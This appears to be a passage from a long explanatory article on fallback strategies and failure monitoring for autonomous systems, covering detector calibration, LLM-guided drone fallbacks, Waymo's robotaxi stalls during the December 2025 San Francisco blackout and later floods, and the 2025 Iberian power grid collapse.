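The engineers set the alarm threshold from recorded faults. They run the system and note the detector's score at the start of each fault, when the position estimate first becomes worse than the planner can tolerate. If a new fault arises under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the recorded ones. With 39 recorded faults there are 40 possible ranks, so a threshold that misses only the lowest two ranks misses 5% of new faults. This miss rate holds even for a crude detector, although a crude one will give more false alarms.

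Sinha and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

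A permitted risk of 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults, and one of 0.1% requires at least 1,000. The new faults must also come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. If they don't, the permitted risk grows by the difference between the two distributions, which the researchers say they can't tightly bound without further assumptions. The calibration runs included rain, snow and night, so the guarantee covers those conditions even though the vision network was not trained on them. It would not cover a condition missing from those runs, such as volcanic ash, though the monitor might still react to it.

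### A language model as judge

Braking on a runway is a reasonable response to almost any loss of vision, but a delivery drone has to choose between continuing, landing elsewhere and waiting, and the right choice depends on what it has seen. In the 2024 system of Sinha and colleagues, the fast detector only flags an anomaly. A large language model then uses a description of the scene to judge whether the anomaly is dangerous and choose a fallback.

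The language model is slow, so the planner has to keep every recovery region within reach until the answer arrives. It computes one path to each region and keeps these paths identical for as long as the answer may take. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared stretch, usually slowing down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the region the language model had chosen. The 2023 planner, which doesn't account for the delay, succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and a planner that started looking for a path only after the alarm succeeded in 15%.

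The 100% figure measures whether the drone reached the chosen place, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for a fallback in 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% and was wrong about 28% of the harmless ones. But GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to answer a query from the drone's computer, compared with 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the simulated drone's speed of 2.5 metres per second, it would fly about 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4 and about 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

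For flights with a real drone, the researchers therefore used the weaker model and kept the speed below 1 metre per second. They allowed 4.3 seconds for an answer, which was long enough for 95% of 500 trial queries. The guarantee would so not hold for about one query in 20, but every query during the flights finished in time. When another drone occupied the landing pad, the test drone diverted to a second pad, and when both pads were occupied, it went to a holding zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground also triggered the alarm. The drone slowed, the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

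Those response times are for 2024 models. A successor paper, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), removes most of the wait by querying the models in advance. During normal flight, one model reads images and marks possible fallback sites, such as empty flat roofs. Another model lists kinds of danger, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". After an alarm, the robot compares descriptions of its surroundings with this list, which takes far less time than a new query, and plans a path around anything too close in meaning to a listed danger. It can learn in this way to avoid a person on a ladder, even if its records contain only people and ladders separately.

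The table gives each method's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of dangerous descriptions and the share of safe descriptions it classified correctly. The methods in the first three rows use the prepared list with different models for comparing meanings.

| Method | Boat scenes (synthetic) | Vehicle scenes (synthetic) | Walking robot on a building site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared list, Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
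| Prepared list, OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Prepared list, Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Best of three language models asked on the spot | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Ganai and colleagues conclude that the prepared list is more accurate than asking on the spot. This holds if one picks the best comparison model for each column, but no single model is best in all three, and an operator in a new environment wouldn't know which to pick. The list also has to include the relevant kind of danger, at least in broad terms.

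### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Detectors can catch nearly all of the failures they target. In one task from *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and a fast check on the consistency of its movements caught 99% of its erratic failures. That figure doesn't measure whether acting on the alarms would help.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this on simulated robot arms. They saved the state of each run at regular intervals, then restarted runs from the saved points more than 128,000 times to compare different responses. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 had a saved point from which carrying on would, by a cautious estimate, have succeeded at least half the time. Also allowing a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, lets go and backs off, raised this number to 34. In the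 other 32 runs, neither response met that threshold at any saved point. In other conditions, the same script made success less likely.

The operator can also stop the run and start again. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts fail, stopping a failing one early saves the equivalent of 0.3 resets, and each false alarm wastes the equivalent of 1.2. Catching every failure then saves 3 resets, so stopping early breaks even at 2.5 false alarms among the 90 good attempts, a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated break-even rates of 2.0% to 3.3% for their own robots, even with an ideal detector that spots every failure immediately. None of the real monitors they tested did better than never intervening, although most had passed the usual detection tests.

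All of their failures came from running out of time, which is a small loss. As with the forecasts of turbulent bursts, an operator can accept more false alarms if each correct alarm prevents a larger loss, such as a collision.

### Forecasting an unfamiliar state

An earlier alarm gives a system more ways to respond. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) presents ODiSAR, which forecasts a robot's motion and checks whether the forecast looks normal. One part of its network predicts, for example, a ship's speed, turning and rolling, and another part reconstructs the prediction. A large reconstruction error suggests that the ship is heading for a state unlike those in the training data. The network also repeats each forecast with random parts switched off, and the spread of the results indicates how uncertain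 the forecast is.

The alarm threshold is the mean error in normal operation plus $k$ standard deviations. With a mean of 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.01 and $k=3$, the threshold is 0.08. If the errors were normally distributed, about one in 740 would exceed the threshold in normal operation, but real errors often have a heavier tail.

Isaku and colleagues tested ODiSAR on a simulated ferry in strong wind, waves and currents, and on a simulated office robot with noise added to its motion sensors. When set to catch 95% of the abnormal periods, it also flagged about 5% of the normal ones for the ferry and 6% for the robot. Its uncertainty estimate was less useful. The estimate was high for most of the correct alarms on the ferry but never high for the robot, even though the network was less accurate there. The researchers suspect the network was overconfident about the robot.

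The researchers call ODiSAR proactive, but they don't report how long before the abnormal motion its alarms came. A forecast made from past motion also can't predict a gust that hasn't begun, only the later effects of one that has. When ODiSAR raises an alarm, it identifies the quantities that look most abnormal and leaves the response to other software. The researchers found it hard to go beyond simulation because adding faults to a physical robot can be unsafe.

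### A guarantee outside the design domain

In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, a study led from the University of York, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that holds outside the operational design domain. They divide everything a ship may meet into a grid of situations, such as "no vessels of type A, few of type B, short time to collision". They use tests to estimate the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. A program then calculates the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations.

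At sea, the system keeps updating these probabilities. If the calculated risk exceeds its limit, the software blocks the worst situation and recalculates the risk, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or it has blocked four situations. In 14 of 20 simulated variants where a fixed controller broke the limits, this procedure brought the system back within them.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

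- The sensors assign the ship to the right situation, and the grid records everything that matters. If it has no entry for fog, a foggy encounter counts as a clear one.
- Engineers have listed the possible failures beforehand.
- The next situation depends only on the present one, and the updated probabilities are correct. After a sudden change, the ship may have to meet the new conditions several times before the estimates catch up.
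- The ship can carry out the block. In the model, a ship in a blocked situation stays there forever and can't fail. In reality it makes a crash stop, and another vessel may still hit it.

The limits were very loose. The chance of a near-collision within 50 situations had to be below 95%, and the chance of having too little time to react had to be below 99%. A ship with a 5% chance of a near-collision in every situation would meet the first limit, since $1-0.95^{50}$ is about 92%. The same calculation could enforce a much stricter limit, but Vázquez and colleagues don't show how often it would then succeed. They also created the unfamiliar conditions by, for example, speeding up other vessels and randomly altering the probabilities of moving between situations already in the grid, whereas an event unknown to everyone would more likely need a new row in the grid.

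### General reactions to events nobody listed

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) proposes building broad rules into autonomous systems, such as slowing down when the system can't understand what is happening. It defines an event as unexpected if the system has no concept for it, or has the concept but can't match the event to it at the time. Its opening example is a group of Japanese drivers who turned round in front of the 2011 tsunami. Some of them had probably not seen the wave and copied the cars ahead.

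The paper is a position paper and reports no tests, but experiments by others come close to several of its proposals.

| Proposed reaction | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|
| Slow down when the situation is unclear | The drone of Sinha and colleagues slowed while a language model judged the keyboard |
| Keep alternative solutions ready | The same drone's recovery regions, and the six-legged robot's map of gaits |
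| Notice that an action isn't working | The six-legged robot gave up gaits that moved it too slowly |
| Look further ahead | The motion forecasts of Isaku and colleagues |
| Ask for help | The drone's queries to a language model, though not to a person |
| Probe an unknown object, copy others, negotiate | None of these experiments |

The untested reactions depend most on other people and objects. Marron and colleagues suggest that a factory vehicle could nudge an object in its path to find out whether it is an empty box. This is sensible unless the object could be hurt or is dangerous to move, such as a sleeping dog or a gas bottle. Copying other vehicles or people works if they know more about the situation. A robotaxi that copies another robotaxi with the same software learns nothing and may make the same mistake.

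### A place that is still safe

Every fallback depends on some state that is safe in the new situation. The 2023 planner of Sinha and colleagues avoids a "catch-all" fallback, for the reason illustrated by the drone over the road, but engineers still had to specify which ground was safe to land on. The proof for the 2024 system also assumes that somebody has supplied recovery regions. It shows that the drone can reach such a region and stay there, but not that the region is free of new hazards, such as a fire on the roof. Ganai and colleagues let the robot look for new sites, but their model sometimes marked places close to people or cars, and the later check can only recognise dangers that resemble an entry on its list.

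The usual safe state for a car is stopped, preferably at the roadside, but pulling over is not safe when a pedestrian is trapped underneath, as in the 2023 Cruise accident. Robotaxis that stop in junctions can also block ambulances, and in heavy rain the roadside may be the first place to flood.

Several fallbacks are better than one if they don't fail together. Suppose a drone has two landing sites, each unusable 1% of the time. If the causes are independent, both are unusable one time in 10,000. But if half of each site's closures come from floods that close both, the drone has nowhere to land about one time in 200.

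## What robotaxis did in a power cut, in floods and in crowds

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis in the city shared the same fallback, which was to ask a human assistant for a confirmation check. The outage led many of them to do this at about the same time, and this overwhelmed the fallback.

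### The power cut, hour by hour

Waymo (2026) described the day in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that regulates its passenger service. San Francisco's emergency and transport departments replied with their own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the mayor's text messages to Waymo's co-chief executive, and Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reprints the Chronicle's article.

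| Time (p.m.) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that blocks the way | SFMTA |
| 3:00 | Waymo starts to call some cars back because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| 5:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
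| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
| 5:46 | The mayor texts Waymo about a car blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives the most reports of stalled cars | SFMTA |
| 8:24 | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

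The cars handled most dark junctions well. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo. The company also says they had no notable trouble in the first hours, but the car at the substation is a counterexample. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) describes another, a robotaxi stuck at a dark light that prompted the first complaint to the city's information line, at 2:30 p.m.

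Waymo could have paused its service earlier. It had known about dark signals since noon and about the power loss in its own buildings since mid-afternoon. At a city hearing in March 2026, its staff said they had not paused the service immediately because they wanted riders to reach their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco also reported that the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. A pause at 3 p.m. would have cost Waymo an evening's fares but given it two hours to get its cars off the streets before the requests surged.

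Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also became overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

### Counting the stalled cars

Accounts of that night give figures from 42 to more than 1,500, mainly because they count different things.

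| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more by those cars |
| 63 | Stops that ended only when someone came to move the car |
| 42 | Separate incidents that people reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight |

The figure 63 comes from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the hearing. It is consistent with Waymo's statement that more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The summary also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but there were 829 cars in the area, so this must be the number of stops. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections, although Waymo says some of the cars it retrieved had parked out of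 the way.

The 1,593 stops include waits in ordinary traffic jams, so they overstate the disruption. City staff filed 42 reports, up from six the previous Saturday, but that count is too low because they had more urgent work to do. In seven of the 42, a stalled car blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes.

None of these figures measures how long each car blocked the road, which matters most. Each stop counts once, whether it lasted two minutes or an hour. City supervisors asked Waymo at the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic, but the company declined to say.

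### Why the fallback failed

Asking a person for help works well when cars need it for unrelated reasons. Suppose a fleet averages 40 requests a minute (the figures here are invented). Chance alone would raise this above 60 in only about one minute in a thousand, so assistants who can answer 140 a minute seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

A blackout then gives many cars the same reason to ask, and requests rise to 200 a minute. The assistants fall behind by 60 every minute, so after 30 minutes 1,800 requests are waiting. A car that asks now will wait

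$$\frac{1{,}800}{140}\approx 13 \text{ minutes}.$$

With half as many cars, the same blackout would produce 100 requests a minute and no lasting queue. An operator can therefore see a fallback work in several small outages and learn little about how it will perform in a larger one. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks during its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages but failed once the fleet had grown and the blackout covered much of the city.

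The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 100 a minute after half an hour, the assistants clear only 40 of the backlog each minute and need another 45 minutes to finish. This may help explain why the city received the most reports after Waymo had suspended its service, although returning cars also had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. A real queue levels off once most of the fleet is stopped in the road, because a waiting car doesn't send another request.

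Waymo's real numbers must have been much smaller than these. Even if its cars had asked for help at all 7,000 dark signals, they would have averaged about 11 requests a minute between noon and 11 p.m. CBS News reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, so each would have received one request every six or seven minutes. The evening peak was well above this average, and the assistants also served cars in other cities. The whole fleet has more than 2,500 cars, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail. Still, on these figures, a shortage of staff may not be the whole explanation. Waymo has not given the number of requests or the time each one took.

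In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, suggests three other possibilities: the cars may have lost their wireless connection, they may have rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo may have managed the queue badly. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers the second car in a line first, that car still can't move until the one ahead does.

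There is some evidence that cars lost their connection. Two days after the outage, a Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that its effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, and CBS News blames the loss of 5G. Waymo's January filing mentions only the number of requests. The cause matters for the remedy because adding assistants wouldn't help cars that have lost their connection.

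Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars needn't send a request at each dark light. In the invented example, this could bring the 200 requests a minute back down towards 40. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, which resembles the monitoring of spare capacity that Woods recommends. On 20 December, such an alert might have warned the company at about 5 p.m., nearly an hour before it suspended the service.

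William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the cars should have relied less on people from the start. He told the Chronicle that they could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to act without the extra check. The 7,000 crossings partly support his view, but a car requests a check when it is uncertain, so the crossings that prompted one may have been the more dangerous ones.

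### Who had seen it coming

Other people had already described most of the situation that Waymo called "a novel challenge". In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) asked Waymo and its competitor Cruise how often their cars had stopped unexpectedly, how often this had impeded emergency crews, and how remote staff could move the cars out of the way. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications.

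A smaller problem had also occurred before the December jam, during an emergency on 8 June 2025. San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's line five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls, but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. In Aven's scheme, the December jam was probably an event whose likelihood those responsible had judged too low, and at most one that was unknown to them.

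In April 2026, at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis also came to an abrupt halt together in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

### The Fourth of July

San Francisco's next large jam followed a scheduled event, the fireworks on 4 July 2026, which drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. When they tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked intersections, and some people were stuck behind them for more than three hours. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks and one caught fire, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which draws on the New York Times.

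*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that some cars ran out of battery and needed a tow. While a stranded electric car has power, an assistant may still be able to guide it away, but once the battery is empty, someone has to fetch it through the same traffic jam.

Emergency crews are supposed to be able to take over a stalled car themselves. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California's transport secretary that this manual override had reportedly not worked as designed. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) also quotes Waymo's reply that it has successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

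Waymo's improvements after December mostly dealt with dark traffic signals and offer little help in a crowd. This is Koopman's problem of fixing one surprise at a time, but these surprises all involve many cars having trouble in one place at once. A limit on the number of cars near a large event would work whatever the trouble was. Smith told ABC7 that keeping robotaxis away from such events may sometimes be a suitable short-term solution, but not a permanent one, because people such as emergency-room staff still have to get to work.

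### Floods, with and without a forecast

Storms are usually forecast, so operators can act before any car is in trouble. In 2026, Waymo came to rely on this advance action after several attempts to solve the problem in the car itself.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into a creek. Waymo then recalled its fleet, which for a robotaxi company mainly means changing the software. According to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), which cites reports on the federal documents, the recall covered nearly 3,800 cars with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) gives the exact number as 3,791. Waymo also said it would limit access to areas where flash floods could occur.

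This didn't solve the problem. On 20 May, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove through several flooded roads with a journalist on board and then left her stranded. Another stood on a main road in water that nearly reached its headlights. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, partly because forecasters expected more rain.

The storm of 18 November in San Francisco is a better test of acting on a forecast, because Waymo had prepared for it. The company told CBS that it had watched the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. It suspended the service at about 11 a.m. By then the streets were flooding, and the mayor counted at least five stalled cars. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped in a flooded junction. Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it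 remotely to the right-hand lane.

A smaller fleet has fewer stalls, but each car is just as likely to stall. If one car in a hundred gets stuck in a flooded city, a fleet of 800 will have about eight stuck cars and a fleet of 400 about four, and any one of them could block an ambulance.

The type of failure also seems to have changed. In San Antonio, the car drove into water it should have avoided, whereas in San Francisco, cars stopped at the water or in it. TuttoTech infers that Waymo had chosen to make its cars stop in uncertain situations. Stopping is safer for the passengers but causes problems for everyone behind them.

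Five days later, Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service from 4 a.m., before the next storm arrived. The city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, and the mayor had been discussing the forecast with the company for days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the cars in the depot prevents them from blocking junctions, whatever the storm brings, but it also gives up every ride, including those the cars could have completed safely. Waymo could not have used a forecast to suspend service in advance on 20 December, because nobody predicts substation fires.

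### When stopping or pulling over does harm

Waymo's worst jams came from cars that stayed where they were, but the Cruise accident of October 2023 involved a car that moved after stopping. A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her 20 feet, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down.

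Pulling over is still sensible after most collisions, because a car that stays stopped in its lane can cause another crash. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove round it safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth swerved and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

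Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes this crash in a review of 78 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. When Waymo's cars made a mistake, it was almost always excessive caution, such as stopping in the wrong place. The review relies on Waymo's own crash reports, but these are detailed enough to show which vehicle hit the other.

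### Crash rates and blocked ambulances

The operators' best argument is that their cars crash much less often than people do. IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, has independently supported Waymo's figures for injuries. According to Streetsblog USA, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind police would normally attend, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in the first kind was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, though differences in how police handle crashes may explain some of the gap.

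These figures only cover crashes, so they leave out a car that blocks an ambulance without crashing and a patient whose condition gets worse during a 40-minute delay. At the March hearing, Waymo cited an 88% reduction in serious crashes in San Francisco. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer the supervisors' questions about the blackout.

Some of the critics' statistics are weak too. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports 219 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2025, up from 69 in 2024, but Waymo also had more cars on the road, and most of the crashes injured nobody. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. That is an increase of 0.4%, not the 2.6% given in the article. A fleet of several hundred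 cars could also hardly change the city's total in either direction.

The records of obstruction are stronger evidence. According to SFist (2026), CNN found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos, including cars that entered construction zones and interfered with emergency crews. Fast Company obtained the records of San Francisco's traffic management centre. *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the centre's calls to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024, when the city began categorising such incidents separately. The long waits on 20 December were therefore an extreme case of an everyday problem.

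A fleet can prevent injuries on ordinary days and still make a disaster worse. Koopman told Reuters that the blackout was "just a shot across the bow" compared with what an earthquake would do. If a city's robotaxis prevent 40 injuries a year and a major earthquake strikes once in 50 years, stalled cars would have to cause 2,000 additional injuries in that earthquake to cancel the benefit. On these invented figures the robotaxis are probably worth having, but that doesn't justify harm in the earthquake that better planning could prevent.

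### The rules since

California's state agencies regulate robotaxis, and its cities have almost no say. San Francisco has therefore had to ask others for rules.

| Measure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds | State law | The Voice of San Francisco |
| Fines for robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles | From 2028 in California | TuttoTech |
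| Emergency plans, joint drills and data on stalled cars, in proportion to fleet size | San Francisco's request to the state, February 2026 | SFMTA |
| A working manual override, and proof that fleets can handle large incidents | The mayor's request to the state, July 2026 | ABC7 San Francisco |
| Federal standards against blocking emergency crews | Congressman Kevin Mullin's proposal, July 2026 | Pho |
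| Extra permits for large fleets | Recommendation by Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator | Cyprus Mail |

In a separate matter, California took its most drastic step in November 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. WOKV's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) gives two of the reasons: three cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were forming a blockade. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions. It had already withdrawn from freeways that May to improve how its cars handle construction zones. The ban shrinks the cars' operational design domain, which works even if nobody has found the fault in the software.

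Waymo told the regulator in January that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. A federal official viewed such incidents differently, writing in a July letter that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

The measures in the table that grow with the fleet best fit the failure of 20 December. The 30-second rule applies to the emergency line, not to the queue of cars waiting for an assistant, and fines punish an obstruction only afterwards. A drill could show beforehand whether the assistants could keep up with the queue. For example, an operator could send them a burst of simulated requests from 800 cars and measure the longest wait, without stopping any real cars.

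Regulators would also need the data to check the results against real emergencies. Waymo at first claimed that its count of 1,593 stops was confidential, and it still treats its regular reports on stalled cars as secret. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion piece by a transport campaigner, lists what the company redacts from these reports, including where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. The city needs those details to work out which fire stations and hospitals a stalled fleet would cut off.

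## Case reports from a power grid, an airliner and AI agents

San Francisco can compare one robotaxi jam with the next. When a disaster has happened only once, investigators can't calculate a failure rate, but they can find out what the people in charge had foreseen and prepared, what they improvised, and what they changed afterwards.

### Voltage that rose too fast

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. A panel of 49 experts appointed by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. The panel's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describe the collapse as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

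Voltage on a large grid depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing work. Long, lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when the voltage rises, can absorb it.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the relation as

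$$Q = P\,\tan(\arccos f),$$

where $P$ is the plant's output, $Q$ the reactive power it absorbs and $f$ its power factor, a fixed setting. At a power factor of 0.98, $Q$ is about a fifth of $P$. If such plants reduce their output by 500 megawatts, they therefore absorb about 100 megavars less (the megavar is the unit of reactive power), and the voltage rises even if it was already too high.

The timeline below combines the panel's slides with POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report.

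| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and frequency swing back and forth in two episodes. Operators calm the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation behind it |
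| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. According to Albustami and Taha, the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts just before the plants disconnected, well below Spain's limit of 435. The transformer's protection responded to excessive voltage on the side away from the main grid, so an operator who watched only the main grid could not have seen the danger.

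Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at its neighbours. Suppose that every megavar of lost absorption causes the loss of another $g$ megavars nearby. An initial loss $q$ then grows to

$$q\,(1+g+g^2+\dots)=\frac{q}{1-g}\qquad\text{for } g<1.$$

With $q=165$, the total is 330 megavars if $g$ is 0.5 and 1,650 if $g$ is 0.9. If $g$ reaches 1, the losses continue until few plants are left. A grid can therefore survive many small disturbances and then collapse after a similar one, because its plants are closer to the point where they disconnect.

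Spain's rules let the voltage on its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts, while generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, depending on their age, which left a margin of at most 5 kilovolts. The usual upper limit elsewhere in Europe is 420. Some plants had also set their protection below the required level, so they disconnected too early.

### Defences built for a different failure

Both countries had automatic load shedding as a fallback, and it worked as designed. When a grid has too little generation, its frequency falls, and load shedding cuts off blocks of customers until supply matches demand again. ENTSO-E's *Technical Background and Recommendations for Defence Plans* (2010) had set out rules for such automatic defences against cascades 15 years earlier. But cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Load shedding addressed the shortage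 of power but not the overvoltage that caused it, and may have made the overvoltage worse.

The panel's simulations showed that the Spanish and Portuguese grids would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe's even with more inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that large spinning generators provide. Some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of these generators.

At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, partly because operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during the swings. Reconnecting them required a manual decision, and the panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds, so only automatic equipment could have acted in time. Even automatic equipment can be too slow. In one of Albustami and Taha's simulations, a disconnection pushed a neighbouring plant past its threshold within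 5 milliseconds, and the fastest device needed 20 milliseconds to start. According to Daily Sabah's *‘Overvoltage’ triggered major April blackout, Spain says*, Spain's minister said that only steps taken beforehand could have managed the chain reaction in the real blackout.

Restarting the grid went better, although operators had to improvise. They planned to begin with power stations that can start without outside electricity, then reconnect the rest step by step. Several of these attempts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas, including some from France and Morocco. Portugal's whole grid was back by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's transmission grid by about 4 a.m.

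González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that the regulator inspected this recovery and called it "swift and effective", but found that Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, had never fully tested the procedure. Some of the power stations in the plan were unavailable on the day.

### How much people knew beforehand

ENTSO-E described the blackout as something nobody had ever theorised about, according to EFE's *ENTSO-E recomienda medidas de control de voltaje para prevenir apagones*. In the same briefing, ENTSO-E's president said that everything the panel recommended could be done the next day. This raises the question of why nobody had applied the remedy before the blackout, if it was so familiar.

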